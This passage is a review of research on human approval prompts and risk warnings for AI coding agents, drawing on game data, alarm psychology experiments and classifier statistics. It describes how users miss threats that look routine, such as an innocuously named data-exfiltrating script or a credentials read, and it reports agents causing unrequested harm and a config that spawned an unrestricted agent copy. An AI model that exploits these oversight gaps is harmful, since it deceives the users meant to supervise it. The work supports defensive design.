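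|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players were best at catching commands that looked destructive. They missed threats like reading a credentials file, which changes nothing, three times as often. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. In the game, this command ran a script that sent data to an outside server, though its name sounds like a routine check. The script appeared in the agent's log just above the prompt, so most players either didn't read it or didn't understand it.

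Players also refused harmless commands that looked dangerous. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes files that the next build will recreate, 45% of the time, and a change to an internal package source 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, some of them by blocking everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### How much can rarity explain?

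About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

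A person can miss a target because they can't distinguish it from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that there was no target, but their ability to distinguish targets didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

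The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Approval prompts may give users similar feedback, because the user approves a command, nothing bad seems to happen, and the work continues. But this feedback is unreliable, since a user who approves a data leak may never find out.

A rough calculation suggests that rarity can't explain the whole gap. In the usual statistical model of such decisions, a shift as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found would lower the game's catch rate for obviously destructive commands from 88% to about 59%. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The estimate could be well off, partly because searching an image differs from reading a command, but it leaves about 45 percentage points that other differences would have to explain.

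The most important difference may be that players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers thought they were doing a coding task. Players also scored points for good decisions, and people who choose to play a game about agent security probably know more about it than most. The dangerous commands also differed. Time pressure, however, probably made the players less accurate.

Users can approve many dangerous actions even when such actions are common. In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked these 59.6% of the time. 88% of them let the assistant phone an airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Some people may have approved an action because they wanted it, not because they failed to notice that it went beyond their request.

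Reducing the number of prompts didn't help Yan's participants catch more overreach. Those with a reviewer model saw fewer prompts, most of them about overreach, but they blocked slightly less of it (53.9%). People who wrote rules by category blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" and then approved the action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The session was also too short to test for fatigue that might set in after 50 prompts.

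### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps users notice a dangerous action. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, a file it built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a short prompt gives no sign of a problem.

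Eighty unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four versions of the prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
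| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the user's restriction. Adding information accounted for most of the improvement over the short prompt. The further gain from organising it was small enough to be due to chance, although reviewers decided somewhat faster.

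The fuller prompt raises the catch rate from 45% to about 76% but takes twice as long to answer. If the short prompt costs $0.50, the fuller one costs $1.02, and wrong refusals cost nothing, the short prompt is best only when the expected loss is between about $1.11 and $1.68. Below that range the action should run without a prompt, and above it the user should see the fuller prompt. On these figures, a separate risk level for short prompts would be nearly useless, and a system that asks at all should usually explain the consequence.

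These catch rates come from a test in which half the requests were unsafe, so they would probably be lower in ordinary work. The volunteers also refused a few more legitimate requests when they had more information, though that difference could also be due to chance.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article, up from 93% in March. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, and it may have measured the two rates differently. Users could approve 97% of prompts and still be reading them carefully. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and no others would approve 99.9% of prompts.

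Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time, but this rate also reflects more than attention. A user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with.

Reviewing code written by agents, a related task, may become habitual over several months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who did this repeatedly. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Some of the extra approvals may have been reasonable because the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure its quality and don't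 claim to have proved that habit caused the change.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any command for a program such as `python`, which is almost as broad. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or selected "don't ask again" for a shell command.

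OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe one configuration file that always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its restrictions removed. They also report that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they are tired, lack expertise, or both.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both. We can't tell from these counts which problem is riskier per session, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

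### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's review of real sessions, which used the two graded scales described earlier, also favours auto mode. It covered only sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm (a severity of at least 7 out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

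This doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Some switch to manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The grading could also count an action as harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, even if the agent suggested it and the user knowingly approved it.

Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, it could also show a difference between two equally safe modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the safety system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 381 manual approval sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, only because the system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or the flagging rates, so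 nobody outside the company can rule this out.

Some biases could favour manual approval instead. For example, auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm in each one. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode and count the harm in all their sessions.

### What follows for the choice of scheme

None of these studies varied the number of risk levels people saw, so they can't show whether the label "high risk" makes people more careful than the label "destructive". Laboratory research on alarms has tested that kind of difference more directly.

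The studies are relevant to where the threshold for asking should be set. In the session of 200 calls described earlier, a system that asks on every write shows 80 prompts, so a table deletion near the end would come after more than 50 others. A graded scheme that asks only about high-risk actions shows six. If the number of earlier prompts causes the decline that Anthropic found, switching to the graded scheme would raise the chance of catching a wrong deletion from about 5% to 17%. A two-class scheme with a narrow definition of "destructive" would have the same advantage. Showing fewer harmless prompts would also make dangerous ones a larger share of the total, although Yan's results suggest this may not help much.

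A catch rate of 17% is still too low to protect a shared database. With the earlier figures, the expected loss would be $1,660 for asking the user about the deletion, compared with $49 for blocking it. For the worst actions, a system needs a block, a sandbox or a reviewer model as well as a prompt, however it classifies their risk.

The game's results also count against asking users only about destructive commands. Players already noticed most of the obviously destructive commands, but often missed commands that read credentials or sent data out. An agent that treats every read as safe would never ask about the credentials file, and one that labels the read "medium" would ask without explaining the danger. With an attribute such as "reads passwords", the user would know what to check.

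Software practitioners seem to want this kind of information. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. They can't learn any of this from a single risk level, however many levels the scale has.

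## Do graded warnings earn more trust than two-class warnings?

Psychologists have compared two-class and graded alarms, mostly in simulations of chemical plants and aircraft. Participants, usually students, respond to alarms while doing another task. None of these experiments involves AI agents, but unlike the approval studies, they vary the number of warning levels and measure how people respond.

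### Ratings, compliance and reliance

Researchers can measure trust in an alarm by asking people how much they trust it or by watching what they do. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means not acting when there is no warning. When a system warns about an agent's action, the user complies by refusing the action or stopping to check it. The user relies on the system by leaving the agent alone when there is no warning.

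People's trust ratings don't always match their behaviour. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010), 56 people ran a simulated chemical plant. A red light meant a container might be faulty, and people decided whether to repair it without seeing any other evidence. Depending on the group, the red light was correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. After 100 practice containers, participants marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line.

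People responded more often to alarms they believed to be accurate. But they gave their lowest trust ratings to the alarm that was right half the time, rather than the one that was nearly always wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was. How often people responded correlated more strongly with their belief in the alarm's accuracy (0.65) than with their trust in it (0.35), and the analysis found no sign that accuracy affected behaviour through trust.

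In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), eighty students sorted products by the length of bars in a picture, with advice from an automated aid. Those who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, while confidence in their own ability made no difference. Unlike the people watching the red light, these students could see the evidence, which may be why the results differ. Either way, a high trust rating is weak evidence that someone will stop at a warning.

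### The cry-wolf effect

People respond slowly or stop responding when an alarm has a low positive predictive value (the share of its warnings that are correct). Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports how individuals responded in what appears to be the same experiment with 56 people. Of the 35 people for whom at least half of the alarms were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three responded to nearly all. Of the 21 people with more accurate alarms, 16 responded to nearly every one.

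Some people respond to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be correct, which is called probability matching. When an alarm is usually wrong, this produces more mistakes than ignoring it altogether. If 30% of an alarm's warnings are right and a person responds to a random 30% of them, 58% of their decisions will be correct, compared with 70% if they ignored every warning.

Ignoring false alarms was sensible in this experiment. Participants lost two points for a missed fault, the same as for a needless repair, and they could use the time they saved to earn points on the other task. But an agent's user has more to lose from a missed danger than from a needless check. A user who has learned to approve everything may be right thousands of times and then approve an action that deletes a database.

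The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check the alarm. In the second experiment, 80 students could open the data behind each warning, which took about eight seconds. No student whose alarm was false 70% or 90% of the time ignored 90% or more of its warnings. Students with the least accurate alarm made the right decision on 98% of its warnings because they checked almost all of them.

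Checking took time away from the other task. In the groups where at least half of the alarms were false, people completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Making each check take about 14 seconds didn't bring the cry-wolf effect back, and only 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80% of the alarms. How much other work people had to do mattered more than the effort of checking.

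Missed faults also affected people's behavior. When people could check, they questioned the green light more often if it was right 93% of the time than if it was right 98% of the time. A few missed dangers might similarly lead users to watch an agent even if they trust its warnings.

Approval prompts often make it hard for users to check an action. To judge `python3 setup.py`, an example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user has to find and read the script. Based on the evidence about alarms, a summary of what the script will change might do more to prevent the cry-wolf effect than a "medium risk" label.

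### From two levels to three

A graded alarm divides its warnings by how likely they are to be correct. In a typical design, green means normal, yellow means a possible fault and red means a probable one. Most risk labels for agents instead describe how much damage an action could do, so the findings on alarms apply most directly to labels that show how likely an action is to be wrong.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988. Participants performed a tracking task while an automated monitor used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a set of numbers was to contain a signal. Clark and Bustamante (2008) report in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* that performance improved on both tasks without the alarm taking up more of people's attention.

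Clark and Bustamante then compared graded and two-class alarms in a simulated cockpit. Forty students kept an aircraft level, managed its fuel and decided whether to respond to engine alarms. The chance of a real malfunction was either 10% or 90%. Graded alarms led to more accurate decisions, especially when malfunctions were rare, but didn't change how inclined people were to respond overall. This is encouraging for using graded warnings with agents, whose dangerous actions are also rare, although in ordinary programming work they are far rarer than 10%.

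*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) provides the clearest evidence on trust. Participants rated a three-level alarm as more trustworthy than a two-class one, complied with its alarms more often, and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. When participants could check the evidence behind an alarm, they made better decisions about alarms with either system. But checking reduced performance on the second task only for people with the two-class alarm. The three levels presumably helped people choose what to check.

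Both systems started warning at the same threshold. The graded one split the warnings into a small group that was usually right and a large group that was usually wrong:

| Warning | Share correct | Share that people acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class alarm | 43% | About 70% |
| Graded, red | 88% | 99% |
| Graded, yellow | 29% | 31% |

People with the graded alarm acted on almost every red warning but ignored most yellow ones, so they acted on fewer warnings overall (47%) than people with the two-class alarm. If they couldn't tell correct yellow warnings from false ones, they acted on about 64% of warnings about real faults and 34% of false warnings, compared with 70% of both for the two-class alarm. Grading the warnings saved a lot of wasted effort but probably didn't help people catch more faults.

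Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that trust may be higher because a yellow light only means that something might be wrong, so people don't count it as a mistake when everything turns out to be fine. If so, a designer could raise trust by rewording uncertain warnings, without making the system any better at finding danger. That would be an honest improvement if the old wording overstated the certainty, but harmful if users then relied on the system for dangers it often misses.

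### Does a fourth level help?

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels. Forty-four students each used one of the alarms to check 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty, while also ordering chemicals. The three alarms were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 warnings. The four-level alarm labelled a container's molecular weight as ok, "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high".

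The table shows how many warnings people acted on. The paper's accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of their mistakes, assuming they couldn't tell correct warnings from false ones of the same colour.

| Alarm | Warnings given, and share correct | Warnings acted on | Needless repairs (estimate) | Faults ignored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 22 | 13 |
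| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that people made fewer wrong decisions with three warning levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. There was no reliable difference in missed faults, which are the more serious mistake, or in performance on their other task. The researchers didn't report trust ratings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a fourth level raises trust as well as accuracy.

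The fourth level may have worked by moving the threshold. People acted on red and most amber warnings but treated yellow almost like green, so in practice they used the four levels as two. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that a two-class alarm with its threshold at amber might have produced the same result.

The figures in the table support that suspicion. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would give 34 warnings, about 23 of them correct. Someone who followed all of them would make 11 needless repairs and miss 6 of the faults that set off warnings in the experiment. That is 17 mistakes, compared with about 18 for people with the four-level alarm. Most people would probably follow such an alarm, because it would be right about 68% of the time, and in the earlier experiment, when alarms were right 70% of the time, people acted on the great majority of them.

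A two-class alarm that sounded only for red cases would also lead to about 17 mistakes, but 15 of them would be missed faults. The experiment penalised both kinds of mistake equally, so its scoring gave no reason to prefer either threshold. A designer who cares more about missed faults would choose the amber threshold. Graded warnings let the person receiving them choose, which is useful if different people face different losses.

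*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) tested warnings with three, four and five levels on 48 people. People made a higher share of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the results for four and five did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that four is best. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit from the fifth level, and the comparison did not include a two-class alarm with a well-chosen threshold.

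### When the system is more accurate

Graded warnings can also make decisions worse. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes an experiment in which people searched baggage images for threats, as subway security staff do. An automated aid labelled the images using either two labels, "danger" and "safe", or four, adding "warning" and "possible-safe". The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and 30% of the images contained a threat.

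With two labels, people became better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the aid became more reliable. With four labels, they improved between 70% and 80% reliability but did worse at 90%. The proposed explanation is that when an aid is accurate, its intermediate labels require an extra decision but add little information. Reaction times didn't reliably confirm this.

Trust followed a similar pattern. At 70% reliability, participants preferred the four labels and rated them higher for competence and reliability. At 90%, they most trusted a third arrangement, in which the system hid the images it judged safe and sent a person only those it judged dangerous. This resembles a reviewer model that lets most of an agent's actions run and interrupts the user only for a few.

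Only 18 people provided usable data, six at each level of reliability. Each person tried both kinds of label, but the decline between 80% and 90% reliability is a difference between two separate groups of six, so a few unusual participants could have produced it. The experiment supports testing graded labels again as a classifier improves, but it doesn't show when to remove them.

The 90% figure also can't serve as a target for agents. If the aid was equally accurate on dangerous and safe bags, 90% reliability would make about 79% of its "danger" labels correct, because almost a third of the bags were dangerous. If only 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous and a classifier had the same reliability, less than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

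### From five colours to two alerts

In April 2011, the US replaced its five-colour terror alert system with two alerts. CBS News reported that an "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, while an "imminent" alert warns of a threat that is credible, specific and impending.

The official reason for replacing the color-coded system was to provide better information. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011) says the new system would "more effectively communicate information about terrorist threats" by giving the public, emergency services and companies timely details. According to The Sundial's *DHS replaces color coded alert system*, the new alerts could include the type of threat, the place and the kind of infrastructure at risk.

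A five-level scale could have included those details, and cutting it to two colours would not have added them. The department later added bulletins about general trends, as its *NTAS Frequently Asked Questions* explains, so the public now receives three kinds of message.

### A classifier that is right in one block out of six

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Claude Code's reviewer model has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, so only about one in six of the actions it blocked would be dangerous.

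The result depends heavily on how common danger is:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

If each of these blocks were a warning to a person, the middle row would be in the range where many of Manzey and colleagues' participants stopped responding. The top row would be worse than any alarm they tested. If the agent behaved better, its users would move up the table and the warnings would seem less trustworthy, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

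Users can't learn much about the system's quality from the fact that nothing usually goes wrong when it doesn't warn. Almost all the actions it allows are harmless (more than 99.9% in the middle row), but 99.9% of actions would be harmless without any classifier.

False alarms matter less when the system sends a block back to the agent than when it shows a warning to a person. A person can ignore a warning, but software enforces a block no matter how many earlier ones were wrong. The agent can also often recover from a wrong block by finding another way to do the task. The reviewer model in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), like those in Claude Code and Codex, gives the agent a reason for the block so that the agent can revise its plan.

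The user may still have to decide whether a block was correct if the agent finds no alternative or the system returns to approval prompts after several blocks. With one correct block in six, a user who overturned every block would usually be right, and could form the same habit as the people who ignored the red light. The reason for the block and an easy way to check it would then be more useful than a risk level.

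The reviewer's two stages could supply graded warnings. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the quick first stage flags about 860 actions, and the slower second stage blocks 48 of those. A designer could label the 48 "red" and the other 810 or so "yellow". About 17% of the red actions would be dangerous, while only one yellow action would be.

Asking the user about every yellow action would cost about $405 at the earlier price of $0.50 per prompt. With a perfect reviewer, that would be worthwhile only if the one dangerous action did more than about $390 of damage. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the damage would have to exceed about $2,900, and the catch rate would probably fall after hundreds of false warnings. Logging the yellow level would cost much less than showing it to anyone.

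### What agent users have been shown

No published study appears to have compared how people respond to graded and two-class risk labels on an agent's actions. Research on user approval of agent actions is scarce too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, but only five of the papers covered that kind of approval.

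Some studies have measured trust in other designs. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a program that lets users set limits when they approve a tool call. A user might allow an agent to search one folder instead of every file it can reach. ConLeash compares each later call with that approval on four properties: what the call reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. The call runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approval on all four.

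Of 16 people who tried ConLeash and a more conventional system, 15 preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 trusted it more than a system in which a language model decides. They granted standing permissions with limits 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the conventional system. Li and colleagues were testing their own design on a small group, but the result suggests that an attribute scheme can earn trust without showing a risk level. Users may value control over the permission more than a judgement of how dangerous it is.

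*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students who used the agent OpenClaw. Their trust also varied by task, depending especially on whether the action was irreversible and whether other people would see it. Eighteen rated the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. When asked what protection they wanted, 15 chose better previews of actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

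More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Hossain and colleagues measured how well people's confidence matched the accuracy of their decisions, using approval prompts with no risk labels or verdicts. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.210 with the short prompt and 0.143 with the one organised around consequences. People given the consequence prompt also answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for the short prompt, but found the work more demanding. To be useful, a graded label would have to improve the match between confidence and accuracy, and a higher trust rating alone wouldn't show that it had.

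Worry doesn't reliably make people careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use programming agents and found that 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who knew of one didn't report approving actions more carefully. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A "high risk" label that only reminds such developers of a danger they already know about may have little effect on what they approve.
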